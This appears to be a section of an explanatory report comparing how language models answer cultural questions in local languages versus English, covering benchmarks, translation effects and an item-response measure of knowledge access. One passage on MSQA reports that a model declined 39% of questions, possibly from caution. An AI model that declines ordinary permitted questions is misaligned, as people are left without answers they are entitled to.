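The published scores cover 250 questions per language, drawn from the more visited pages. A program marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. In the table, "chat" means a version trained to follow instructions, and "base" means one trained only to continue text.

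| Model | Average score in the local language (%) | Mother tongue effect (points) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (chat) | 34.4 | +6.1 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (base) | 34.3 | +6.4 | 46 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 34.0 | +3.1 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (chat) | 27.7 | +4.0 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 26.9 | +2.7 | 45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (chat) | 26.9 | +24.2 (formatting fault) | left out |
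| Llama 3.1 70B (chat) | 21.7 | +0.5 | 40 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (base) | 21.6 | −2.2 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (base) | 19.7 | +2.5 | 40 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (chat) | 10.1 | −5.4 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (chat) | 2.5 | −1.5 | 8 |

The stronger models did better in the local language, and the weakest did better in English or about equally well in both. CUS-QA showed a similar split for Ukrainian. The effects for the top models are slightly larger than the table suggests, because its averages appear to include English itself with an effect of zero. The paper's text gives 6.3 points for Gemini, 6.6 for Llama 405B and 3.2 for GPT-4o.

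Consistency was below 50% for every model, and we can use it to estimate how often a model was right in only one language. Out of 100 local questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash got about 34 right in the local language and 28 right in English. With a consistency of 46%, it must have got about 20 right in both languages, 14 only in the local language and 8 only in English. (If success in the two languages were unrelated, the consistency would be about 18%.) This estimate is rough because it treats 30 very different languages as one, but it shows that the effect of +6 is the difference between about 14 correct answers lost by translating the questions into English and about 8 gained.

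Results for single languages vary widely, from −10 to +16 points for Gemini. With 250 questions, and answers that differ on about 22% of them, chance can produce a gap of about 6 points either way. A gap of 3 points in one language therefore means little, but the average over 30 languages is much more reliable. Averaged over the ten models other than Claude, the mother tongue effect was 1.6 points both on the hidden half of the questions, which come from less visited pages, and on the other half.

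### Claude's 24 points and other marking problems

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 24-point effect comes from a formatting error. The prompt told models to reply with only a name, number or place, but when the question was in English, Claude wrote out its reasoning and the marking program could not find the answer. Claude scored 4.8% on questions written in English and about 3% on local questions translated into English. The large effect is the gap between these low scores and its normal score of about 27% in the other languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev say that the low English scores do not indicate a lack of knowledge, and they left Claude out of their results on transfer.

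Other chat models had milder versions of the same problem. GPT-4o and Gemini put "answer is" before most of their English answers, but the program could remove that phrase. Some models replied in full sentences, and the program often could not remove the extra words. These faults were more common in English, so they could have lowered every chat model's English score and made its local-language score look better by comparison.

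The Llama results suggest that faulty formatting was not the main cause of the mother tongue effect. Base models saw five worked examples before each question and followed the format much better. If faulty formatting had produced the effect, it should have been smaller in the base version of Llama 405B than in the chat version, but it was larger, at 6.4 points compared with 4.0.

The spelling of names is a more serious concern, since names are the most common type of answer. A program that requires an exact match rejects any English spelling of a Russian surname that isn't on its list. Nguyen and colleagues had native speakers mark 68,067 answers to riddles by hand, and found that exact matching missed many valid answers and changed the ranking of models. Wrongly rejected spellings lower the English scores, so the true mother tongue effect is probably somewhat smaller than the published one.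 In CUS-QA, however, the model judge's errors favoured English.

### Russian falls from 7th to 21st

Russian was the 7th easiest of the 31 languages when models answered local questions in the local language, but the 21st when they answered the same questions in English. No other language dropped by more than five places. Bengali rose from 26th to 4th, Urdu from 26th to 12th, and Hindi from 14th to 5th. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that the models' proficiency in these three languages may be a bigger problem than the difficulty of the questions.

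By the same reasoning, the models handle Russian well, and the English versions of the Russian questions put them at a disadvantage. They may have learned facts about Russian television or regional politics almost entirely from Russian text. The English spelling of Russian names may also have caused some wrong answers.

However, a change in rank can exaggerate a change in score. Bengali, Urdu and Hindi overtook Russian, which accounts for three of the fourteen places and requires no change in Russian's own score. If the languages in the middle had similar scores, a change of a few points could account for many of the other places. Hupkes and Bogoychev publish the scores for single languages only as charts, so there is no exact figure for the Russian gap.

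*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reuses some of the same questions to test the opposite direction, from English into other languages. It takes only the questions written in English, because the others have a translation into just one language. When asked in other languages about facts from the English-speaking world, GPT-5 scored 65.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash 54.3 and DeepSeek's model only 29.8, on a measure that rises with both transfer and overall accuracy. These scores don't show whether Russian facts now carry over into English better than they did in 2024.

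### Human and machine translation

Every model scored lower on average on English questions translated by Google than on the same questions translated by people, with average losses of 0.4 to 5.8 points. Hupkes and Bogoychev think some machine translations were bad enough to make a question unanswerable. The ranking of the models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the same ranking), but the ranking of the languages changed more (0.88).

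Russian, Swedish and Urdu were exceptions, with higher average scores on the machine translations than on the human ones. The paper does not explain this. Machine translations may stay closer to the English wording, which could help a model that learned the fact in English. The human translators may also have made more mistakes in these languages, or written the reference answers in forms that models seldom use. A Russian score can't be treated as a measure of knowledge alone until someone has checked the translation, and a human translation isn't necessarily better than a machine one.

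For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate an English exam-style test into 41 languages, and native speakers then improved some of the translations. Where the editors were professionals, they changed 789 questions per language, or 38.5% of their set. Not every change fixed an error, since the editors also improved the style. Translation software has improved since then, and several of the newer studies use language models to translate.

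### What tests translated from English miss

Even a perfect translation doesn't change what a question is about. Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators review 2,850 questions from MMLU, the English test on which they based their own, with 50 from each of its 57 subjects. The annotators judged that 28% of the questions required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect.

Most of this knowledge was American or European. Of the culture tags, 86.5% were Western, and about three quarters of those concerned the United States. Of the region tags, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe. One question is about voting behaviour in the United States, and it still tests knowledge of American voters when translated into Ukrainian. Another uses the phrase "Mom & Pop" for a small family business, so the Ukrainian version depends on whether the translator found a Ukrainian expression for it.

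A high score on the "cultural" part of such a test therefore shows that a model can answer questions about America in Ukrainian. The choice of questions also affects how models rank. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on different parts of the test and counted 13 changes of rank for Ukrainian, making its rankings among the least stable of the 42 languages.

The locality effect in *MultiLoKo* measures the same problem. Depending on the language, it ranged from −22 to +14 points for GPT-4o, from −21 to +15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from −13 to +17 for Llama 405B. These differences nearly cancel out across languages, so no model's average was more than about 3 points from zero. The average alone would suggest that translated questions are good enough, but they could badly mislead a developer who wants to know which languages need work. Some of the variation, though, comes from the difficulty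 of the local questions.

The models ranked in the same order on local and translated questions, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suggest that translated tests may be adequate for comparing models. But they tested only 11 models, with average scores from 2.5 to 34%. When models differ that much, almost any test will put them in a similar order.

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) accounted for each model's general strength. They ran 29 models on translated MMLU and on seven sets of questions written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian or Lithuanian. They first predicted each model's score on the native questions from its size and its reading ability in the language, then checked whether adding its translated MMLU score improved the prediction.

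The translated test explained a further 13% of the variation between models (95% interval 4 to 25%) on Swedish university entrance and professional exams. On *SwedishFacts*, a set of questions about Swedish people and events, it gave no improvement distinguishable from chance. Only 14% of the exam questions needed cultural knowledge, compared with 98% of those in *SwedishFacts*. The format may also have contributed, because *SwedishFacts* was the only set without answer options. Of the other five sets, three showed a clear improvement and two a marginal one. A translated test can therefore be some guide to a native one when their content overlaps, but Thellmann and colleagues found it much less useful for questions about a country's own people and events.

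### Newer models on native questions

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent scores. Native speakers wrote 1,064 short-answer questions in 11 languages from local sources, such as the Russian research library CyberLeninka. Each model was asked every question five times in the question's original language. The scores below combine the share of all questions a model got right with its accuracy on the ones it attempted.

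| Model | 92 Russian questions, in Russian | 151 English questions, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.3 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.6 | 57.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.0 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.5 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.8 | 58.4 |

By mid-2026, most leading models answered questions about Russian culture in Russian about as well as questions about English-language culture in English. The two sets of questions differ, though, and with only 92 in Russian, a difference of several points could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7's low Russian score may reflect caution, since it declined to answer 39% of the questions across all languages, while most of the other models declined fewer than 5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked all the answers, including its own, but human markers agreed with it on 98% of a sample of 600 and found no sign that it favoured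 its own answers.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models' ranking with their ranking on SimpleQA, a test of general facts in English. Qwen 3.5 Plus fell from second place to eighth, and GPT-5.2 rose from seventh to third. The tests differ in both language and content, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two changed the rankings. The changes are still a reason not to infer local knowledge from an English test.

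### When newer studies translate the same questions

The most recent comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether translating questions into English helps. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 14 languages, including Russian and Belarusian. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.48% correctly in the original languages and 36.40% when GPT-4o had translated them into English.

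The model could search the web in both cases, so this was not a closed-book test. In the original languages, search raised its score from 37.89% to 44.48%. Its English score with search was slightly lower than its original-language score without search. English search terms may have brought up fewer local pages, but we can't tell without a closed-book score in English.

The design of the questions may matter more. Lin and colleagues told their writers not to give explicit hints about the culture, because people seldom say which country they are in when they ask a question. A question in Kazakh about a public holiday therefore points to Kazakhstan through its language. An English translation loses this clue, and the right answer may be different unless something else in the text indicates the country. Some of the 8 points probably come from questions whose right answer changed in translation.

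*MSQA* reports the opposite result in a smaller experiment, where direct answers scored 21.1 in the original language and 25.5 after translation into English. Chen and colleagues do not break these scores down by model or language. Both scores are well below the best models' scores on the full test, and English also tended to help the weaker models in *MultiLoKo*.

Chen and colleagues looked for direct English evidence for the 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43. So the model may have learned some of the facts from local-language text but been able to use them only when the question was in English.

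The way the questions were selected could also have favoured English. The writers were encouraged to try their questions on commercial models, and questions that models got right too often went back for review. This leaves wordings that models happened to get wrong in the original language. The English versions never went through this filter, so some would be easier by chance alone. The models tested in *CulturALL* did worse in English despite a similar filter, which makes that result more convincing on this point.

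Translating riddles into English can help a model that is weak in the local language, but only partly. The best model in Nguyen and colleagues' tests solved 79.4% of the riddles overall, but no model solved more than 22% in Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, or Mongondow, a language of Indonesia. For five of the communities where models did worst, translation into English closed about a fifth of the gap in scores with communities whose languages have plenty of text. The rest of the gap could come from knowledge the models lack or from clues lost in translation.

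Chinese and Korean have much more text available, and *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that almost all the models it covers answered questions in these languages better in the original than in English translation. These included Llama 3 models that mostly replied in English whatever the language of the question, so their advantage must have come from reading the question in Chinese or Korean. Either the original wording helped them recall the fact, or the translation had lost information needed to answer.

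### Telling the three effects apart

The simplest way to find out whether a translation has changed a question is to give both versions to someone who knows the culture and reads both languages. If that person can answer the original but not the translation, as with the sugar bowls, a model's wrong answer to the translation is not evidence about what it knows. A right answer is weaker evidence of knowledge when the translation makes it easier to guess, as with the lamb stew. Zhang and colleagues asked native-speaking translators to score the machine translations in their study for lost meaning and mistranslated cultural terms. Most large comparisons do not report results separately for the questions that pass such a check.

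After removing faulty translations, a study has to count both the questions a model answers correctly only in Ukrainian, where asking in English hid its knowledge, and those it answers correctly only in English, where asking in English revealed it. The two kinds can offset each other, so a language gap near zero, like GPT-5's on the Ukrainian questions, can conceal them.

So far, a model that reads the local language poorly seems to show more of what it knows when asked in English, as with Bengali in 2024 or the hardest riddles now. Asking in the local language seems to work better when the model reads it well and much of the relevant writing is in that language, as with Russian, Chinese and Korean. Ukrainian could fit either pattern depending on the model, and *MultiLoKo* has no Ukrainian questions that would help to settle it.

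Asking in both languages produces more correct answers than asking in either one alone. By the reconstruction above, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered about 42 of every 100 local questions correctly in at least one of the two languages, compared with 34 in the local language. Asking a second time in the local language, with slightly different wording, might also have produced some of those 8 extra answers.

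## Separating skill in a language from access to cultural knowledge

Studies that compare raw scores disagree about whether models answer cultural questions better in English or in the local language. Raw scores reflect both skill in the language and access to cultural knowledge, so a weakness in one can hide a strength in the other.

### Studies in which English did better

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on everyday customs in China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. They reused the GeoMLAMA questions, 125 per country, and machine-translated them into Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili. Each question named the country it was about.

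Models scored higher in English than in the country's own language in 26 of 32 comparisons. GPT-4, the strongest model, scored 81% in English and 70% in Hindi on questions about India, and 53% in English and 45% in Swahili on questions about Kenya. It did better in the local language on questions about China (89%, against 85% in English) and Iran (51%, against 44% in English).

Some of the lowest scores have little to do with knowledge. The models had to answer in the language of the question, and a reply counted as correct only if it contained the right answer. Falcon-40B scored 0% in Hindi and Persian, while random guessing would have scored about 25%, so it must have failed to follow the instructions or to write in the language.

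In a second task, the models had to fill in the missing country in a statement about a custom, and the GPT models often did better in the local language. On statements about Kenya, GPT-4's score rose from 45% in English to 61% in Swahili. On statements about Iran, GPT-3.5's score rose from 53% in English to 76% in Persian. But these gains may be lucky guesses, because a model that tends to answer "Iran" in Persian will do well on statements about Iran regardless of its cultural knowledge. When Shen and colleagues asked where a statement that is true everywhere, such as "Accidents can happen to anyone", was most likely to hold, GPT-3.5 picked Iran 19% of the time in English and 71% in Persian.

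In *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) also found that models usually did best in English, this time on a much larger test called XNationQA. They took 1,760 wars, leaders, national parks and UNESCO sites in nine countries, including Russia, from lists in the English Wikipedia. For each one, they wrote four versions of a multiple-choice question in English about a year or a place, then translated them into six other languages, including Russian, for a total of 49,280 questions.

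GPT-4 scored 4 to 8 points lower in Russian than in English, depending on the subject, and Mixtral, a downloadable model, scored 10 to 18 points lower. These are averages across all nine countries, and the scores for Russia alone appear only in charts. Tanwar and colleagues say that models generally did not score best in a country's own language, even on questions about that country.

The design favours English because every fact comes from an English source. Many of the facts would also be unfamiliar to most people in the country. One question asks for the birth year of Alejandro Lerroux, a Spanish politician born in 1864, with three other years as the wrong options. The translations may also have lowered some scores. Language experts graded a sample for grammar, fluency and coherence, and Russian received the lowest average of the six languages, 4.25 out of 5. As in the study by Shen and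 colleagues, some models scored far below chance. Llama 2 7B got 3.8% on four-option Hindi questions about UNESCO sites.

Tanwar and colleagues also measured how many facts a model knew in all seven languages, out of those it knew in at least one. For GPT-4 this was 63% for UNESCO sites but only 28% for leaders' birth years. For English, German, Spanish and Russian alone, the figures rose to 82% and 51%. The seven-language percentages are not comparable with consistency between two languages, because a failure in any one of the seven excludes a fact.

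The models' average scores across all languages were often higher for questions about China, India and Japan than for questions about Germany or Spain, even though the models did worse in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese than in German or Spanish. So a model can be weak in a country's language and still know a good deal about the country.

Some recent models are still slightly more accurate in English. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) compares downloadable models on the mythology of ten cultures and finds an average accuracy of 0.23 in English and 0.19 in the local languages. Three models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, did slightly better overall in the local languages. Every chat model in the comparison did better in the local language for at least some cultures.

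### A study in which the local language did better

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, used short-answer questions about everyday life from BLEnD, a test with separate questions and answers for each country. They asked 500 questions about each country in its own language and in English, and 500 matching questions about the United States in every language. One question asks at what age children start preschool in China, and its counterpart asks the same about the United States. These are the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

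| Questions about | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 83 | 82 |
| China | 70 | 76 |

Switching to Chinese lowered the model's score by one point on American life and raised it by six on Chinese life. On average, the eight models scored 8.8 points higher in the local language for China and 15.7 points higher for Indonesia, but about one point lower for Iran. Ying and colleagues attribute the result for Iran to models such as Bloomz, which had little or no Persian in their training text.

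Ying and colleagues also ran three of the smaller models on general tests, and all three did better in English. On a translated version of MMLU, Llama 3 8B scored 64.4% in English, 54.5% in Chinese and 52.4% in Indonesian. A model can therefore answer questions about China better in Chinese than in English, even if it does worse in Chinese on general tests.

To look for a cause inside the models, the researchers recorded which neurons, the small computing units of the network, were most active in each layer as a model answered. They then counted those that were active when it answered in Chinese but not when it answered the same question in English. In Llama 3 8B, these made up a larger share of the active neurons for questions about China than for questions about the United States. Indonesian, Persian and Korean showed the same pattern, and Sundanese, where the local language gave no advantage,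 showed the opposite. Spanish did not fit. The finding is only a correlation. Answers about Chinese customs may contain more words with no close English equivalent, which could activate different neurons even if the model recalls the facts in the same way.

Shen, Tanwar and their colleagues translated their questions from English. Ying and colleagues started with questions adapted to each country, and the English versions were translations. This difference could explain much of the disagreement, and also matters for the study that tries to resolve it.

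### Subtracting proficiency

Zhang and colleagues estimated language proficiency and access to cultural knowledge separately. For each local language, they gave each model culture-agnostic and culture-specific multiple-choice questions, with both types asked in English and in the local language. The 2,058 culture-agnostic questions came from Global-MMLU. The culture-specific ones came from tests written in each language, such as CMMLU for Chinese and INCLUDE for Polish.

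The difference in accuracy between the two languages on culture-agnostic questions shows how much the model loses by working in the local language. If its accuracy drops less on culture-specific questions, or rises, something about the local language must be helping it with local facts.

Comparing percentages directly would be misleading, because the two sets differ in difficulty. A rise from 50% to 60% is easier to achieve than a rise from 85% to 95%, which removes two thirds of the remaining errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of a question. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is

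P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Both are measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 70% is a ratio of 70 to 30, or 2.33, so its log-odds are 0.85.

Each model gets a separate θ for each of the four sets, but a question keeps the same b in both languages. The difficulty then cancels out when we subtract one language from the other, which leaves three quantities:

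- GlobalGap = θ(culture-agnostic, local language) − θ(culture-agnostic, English)
- LocalGap = θ(culture-specific, local language) − θ(culture-specific, English)
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures proficiency. LocalGap is the language gap used so far, but in log-odds instead of percentage points. KnowledgeGap estimates knowledge access.

Suppose a model answers 70% of the physics questions correctly in English and has a GlobalGap of −0.79. In the local language, its log-odds of answering correctly fall from 0.85 to 0.06, so its score drops 19 points to about 51%, even though the questions have nothing to do with local culture.

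Suppose a model has a GlobalGap of −0.54 and a LocalGap of +0.22, and answers 60% of the cultural questions correctly in English. If weaker proficiency were the only difference, it would score about 47% in the local language, but it actually scores about 65%. The KnowledgeGap is 0.22 − (−0.54) = 0.76, which is the distance between 47% and 65% in log-odds. Someone who saw only the 60% and 65% would conclude that the language made little difference.

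### Results for 13 languages

Zhang and colleagues tested 79 models, from ones with under a billion parameters to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 13 languages besides English. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language pairs. They call this advantage "masked" because weak proficiency often hides it in the raw scores.

| Languages (average over models) | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
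|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |
| Dutch, Hindi, Korean, Persian, Polish | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |

(The last column differs slightly from the difference between the other two because of rounding.)

The study also includes Bengali, Greek, Nepali and Telugu, which have less text. GlobalGap and LocalGap tended to be lower for languages with less text, but KnowledgeGap showed no clear trend. More text in a language seems to improve a model's general skill in it more than it changes the relative advantage for local facts.

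The four commercial models had some of the smallest proficiency losses, so their advantage in the local language was visible in most of the raw scores. In the Ukrainian results from CUS-QA, stronger models also did relatively better in the local language. Within a model family, larger models tended to have a higher LocalGap. KnowledgeGap rose with size too, but less steadily, and in the Qwen 3.5 family it peaked at around nine billion parameters.

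KnowledgeGap also varied with where a model's developer is based. Six Chinese models averaged 1.44 in Chinese, compared with 0.74 for all the others. Three French models averaged 1.05 in French, compared with 0.75 for the others. But two models built for European languages in general had a KnowledgeGap of 0.64 across French, Polish, Dutch and Greek, the same as the rest.

A comparison by Chen and colleagues on the French questions in MSQA supports the same conclusion. CroissantLLM, a small model trained with a focus on French, scored 13.1, while a general Qwen3 model of similar size scored 3.6. They describe this as a trend and not a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in many other ways.

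Zhang and colleagues also tested five models that developers had adapted to one language after the main training. The changes below are relative to the average of general models in the same language.

| Model | Language | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap | Change in KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri 8B | Greek | −0.44 | +0.39 | 0.83 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi 7B | Greek | −0.47 | +0.48 | 0.94 | +0.44 |
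| Bielik-Minitron 7B | Polish | −0.41 | +0.75 | 1.16 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind | Persian | −0.55 | +0.14 | 0.69 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2 8B | Arabic | −0.23 | +0.31 | 0.54 | −0.16 |

All five adapted models did better on cultural questions in their own language than in English, and had a smaller proficiency loss than the general models. Only the Greek and Polish models had a larger KnowledgeGap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adaptation added cultural knowledge to the Greek and Polish models, but mostly improved how well the Persian and Arabic models handled the language.

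Checking this explanation requires testing each model before and after adaptation. The comparison here uses an average of many general models, which may have been better or worse than the adapted model was before adaptation. The gap can also grow because a model got worse in English.

The number of questions limits what we can say about any single model. Polish has 75 cultural questions, Japanese 73 and Persian 185. If a model scores near 50% and is right in only one of the two languages on 30% of the questions, the margin of error for its LocalGap is about 0.5 with 75 questions and 0.3 with 185. PersianMind's fall of 0.16 is well within the margin for Persian. All 79 models also answered the same questions, so the 98% does not come from a thousand separate tests. If the questions happened to favour the local language, they would favour it for most of the models.

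### Whether translation could produce the advantage

Human translators put the culture-agnostic questions from English into the local languages, and software translated the culture-specific questions from the local languages into English. The translated versions may be harder, as the previous section showed, and lower scores on either set of translations would raise KnowledgeGap.

Suppose that translation lowers a model's log-odds by *t* in either direction and that the local language gives no better access to local facts. Culture-agnostic questions are translated into the local language, so GlobalGap is the true difference in proficiency minus *t*. Culture-specific questions are translated into English, so LocalGap is that difference plus *t*. KnowledgeGap, which is LocalGap minus GlobalGap, is then 2*t*, even though access is the same in both languages.

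A KnowledgeGap of 0.76 would need a *t* of 0.38, which would lower a score from 70% to about 61%, a large loss for a multiple-choice question. In MultiLoKo, machine translation lowered average scores by at most 5.8 points compared with human translation, though human translation may also lower scores.

Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this problem. Native speakers graded the English translations of the cultural questions from 1 to 3, and the researchers removed every question graded below 3. The share graded 1 ranged from none in Telugu to 7% in Nepali. This should have removed most of the outright mistranslations into English. However, the reviewers spent only about two hours on each language, which would be about seven seconds per question for a language with 1,000 questions. They also checked only the cultural questions, not the translations of Global-MMLU out of English. Even an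 accurate translation can lack a familiar phrase that helps a model recall the fact.

A better check is to compare two kinds of question that were translated in the same direction. The study by Shen and colleagues allows this because all of its questions were originally in English. It includes GPT-3.5's scores for every country in every language. The table shows how many points the model gained or lost when the questions were in another language instead of English.

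| Language | On the country where people speak it | On the other four countries (average) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −3 | −9 | +6 |
| Hindi | −20 | −28 | +8 |
| Persian | +1 | −20 | +21 |
| Swahili | −19 | −17 | −2 |

In three of the four languages, switching from English lowered GPT-3.5's score less on questions about the language's home country than on questions about the other countries. So even though the study found English better, there is some sign that each language gives an advantage on its own culture, masked by the model's weaker skill in that language. With 125 questions per country, only the difference for Persian is clearly larger than chance would explain. Part of that difference may come from the model's tendency to give Iranian answers in Persian, which would raise its score on questions about Iran and lower it on the others.

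A larger test, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), works in the opposite direction. It collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams and licence tests. GPT-5.5 translated all of them into English, including those on mathematics and science, and sorted them by the regional knowledge they need. The table shows the score in the original language minus the score in English, in percentage points, for three of the four categories.

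| Model | No regional knowledge needed | Widely documented regional facts | Facts found mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.2 | +2.1 | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −10.1 | −7.6 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −16.3 | −19.2 | −5.9 |

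The first column supports the objection. Three of the leading models did better in the original language even on questions that need no regional knowledge. Gemini is unlikely to be more proficient in 91 languages on average than in English, so translation into English probably made the questions harder, or the models had already seen some of the original exam questions in training. In Zhang and colleagues' study, where questions of this kind started in English, the leading models did better in English. The direction of translation therefore seems to affect the estimate of proficiency, and so KnowledgeGap as well.

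The last column shows that translation is probably not the whole explanation. All 23 models tested did relatively better in the original language on facts from local sources than on questions that need no regional knowledge. Converting the average scores to log-odds and subtracting, as Zhang and colleagues do, gives a difference of 0.2 to 0.5 for each model, and about 0.3 on average. That is less than half of the roughly 0.7 they found, although the languages, questions and models also differ.

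Even 0.3 may be too high. A question about a folk instrument can lose more meaning in translation than one about algebra, so using the same direction for both doesn't fully remove the problem. The categories are also imperfect, since human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5's labels on only 76% of a sample. Mislabelled questions would tend to make the categories look more alike, which would hide part of a real difference.

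The middle column helps explain the results of XNationQA. Wars, heads of state and UNESCO sites are mostly widely documented facts. On such facts, the four commercial models in *INCLUDE-2.0* had about the same gap as on questions that need no regional knowledge. The models had an extra advantage in the original language on facts that are hard to find in English, and a usually smaller one in the fourth category, which covers questions whose answer depends on the country, such as speed limits. A test made from lists in the English Wikipedia has few questions of either kind, so it would mostly miss these advantages.

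### When a model has little knowledge to lose

KnowledgeGap can also be positive because a model can answer few of the cultural questions in either language without guessing. Random guessing among four options scores about 25%, and the formula Zhang and colleagues used does not correct for this.

Suppose a model's ability is 0.8 lower in the local language on both culture-agnostic and cultural questions, and it guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. If it knows 70% of the culture-agnostic answers in English, it will score about 78% in English and 63% in the local language, for a GlobalGap of −0.69. If it knows only 20% of the cultural answers in English, it will score 40% and 33%, for a LocalGap of −0.32. KnowledgeGap is then 0.37, even though the model has no better access to the facts in the local language.

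Guessing could inflate the results for weak models, and for any language whose cultural questions are much harder than the general ones. It can't explain a positive LocalGap, because it makes a gap smaller but doesn't reverse it. The results for leading models are therefore more convincing than those for small ones. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, the four commercial models scored between 56% and 75% on facts from local sources, well above chance.

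Questions without answer options avoid the problem of guessing, but a model's accuracy can still be so low in one language that it has little room to fall in another. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 100 questions for *NaijaFacts* about population and health statistics in Nigeria, such as the fertility rate in a given year. They asked eight models each question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, then asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States.

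| Questions about | Asked in English | Asked in Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20% | 11% |
| United Kingdom | 49% | 28% |
| United States | 50% | 27% |

Switching to Yorùbá lowered the models' scores by 9 percentage points on questions about Nigeria and by 22 to 24 on questions about the other two countries. In log-odds, Yorùbá's advantage on Nigerian facts is only about 0.3, which could easily be due to chance with 100 questions, although it looks much larger in percentage points. Afolabi and colleagues explain the gap more simply. They say that switching languages lowers scores most where a model knows more to begin with, and no model got more than 31% of the Nigerian questions right in any language.

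There is also little reason to expect Yorùbá to help here, because facts about a country are not always first recorded in its local language. English is Nigeria's official language, and the government publishes its statistics in English.

Afolabi and colleagues then asked the questions in each Nigerian language but let the models answer in English. The average score changed by less than two points in every language, which shows that writing the answer in Yorùbá was not the main obstacle. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that a model that gets a Nigerian fact wrong in Yorùbá does not know the fact. That conclusion is too strong, because the same models got about nine more questions in a hundred right when the question was in English. The models may have misread the question or failed to connect it with a fact they had learned in English.

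They contrast their result with Afri-MCQA, a study of everyday African culture, which found that weak language skills limited models more than missing knowledge did. Models know a fair amount about everyday culture from the web, so a language barrier can hide more knowledge there. Zhang and colleagues' claim that improving proficiency could "unlock" hidden knowledge should therefore hold best for subjects that people write about often.

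### What is missing for Ukrainian and Russian

Zhang and colleagues' 13 languages include neither Ukrainian nor Russian. The only Slavic language is Polish, with 75 cultural questions. All the questions are multiple choice, and Zhang and colleagues warn that models may behave differently when they have to write their own answers. For example, a model can recognise "Pavlo Skoropadskyi" in a list of four names even if it can't recall the name without the list.

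CUS-QA could supply open-ended cultural questions for a Ukrainian estimate, but it has no culture-agnostic questions to use as a control. Global-MMLU has such questions in Ukrainian, but they are translated from English, so combining the two tests would repeat the problem with translation. Science questions from Ukrainian school exams would be a better control. Translators could translate them into English in the same way as the cultural questions, and also into Russian. In Russian, both kinds of question would then be translations.

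## How training text shapes answers in Russian and Ukrainian

Kivirma is a pastry from Gagauzia, a region of Moldova where many people speak Russian. *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (Lavrouk, Naous et al., 2025) asked several popular chatbots in Russian where kivirma comes from. Each named a different post-Soviet country, and none was correct.

Food is convenient for tracing such errors back to the training text because a program can search millions of web pages for a dish's name and check which countries those pages mention. Lavrouk and colleagues did this with BORSch, their collection of dishes with names in Russian, Ukrainian or both. BORSch has no English questions, but models get questions about the same dishes in Russian and in Ukrainian, which allows a comparison that the exams and quizzes in earlier sections don't.

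### Finding and labelling the dishes

The researchers found 676 dishes in Russian and 415 in Ukrainian on Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia, but fewer than a fifth came from post-Soviet countries. To find more, they searched the Russian and Ukrainian parts of mC4, a large public collection of web pages in many languages, for the three or four words that came just before a known dish, as "how to cook" might in English. A person chose five of the 100 most common phrases, and a program extracted every word or pair of words that followed them.

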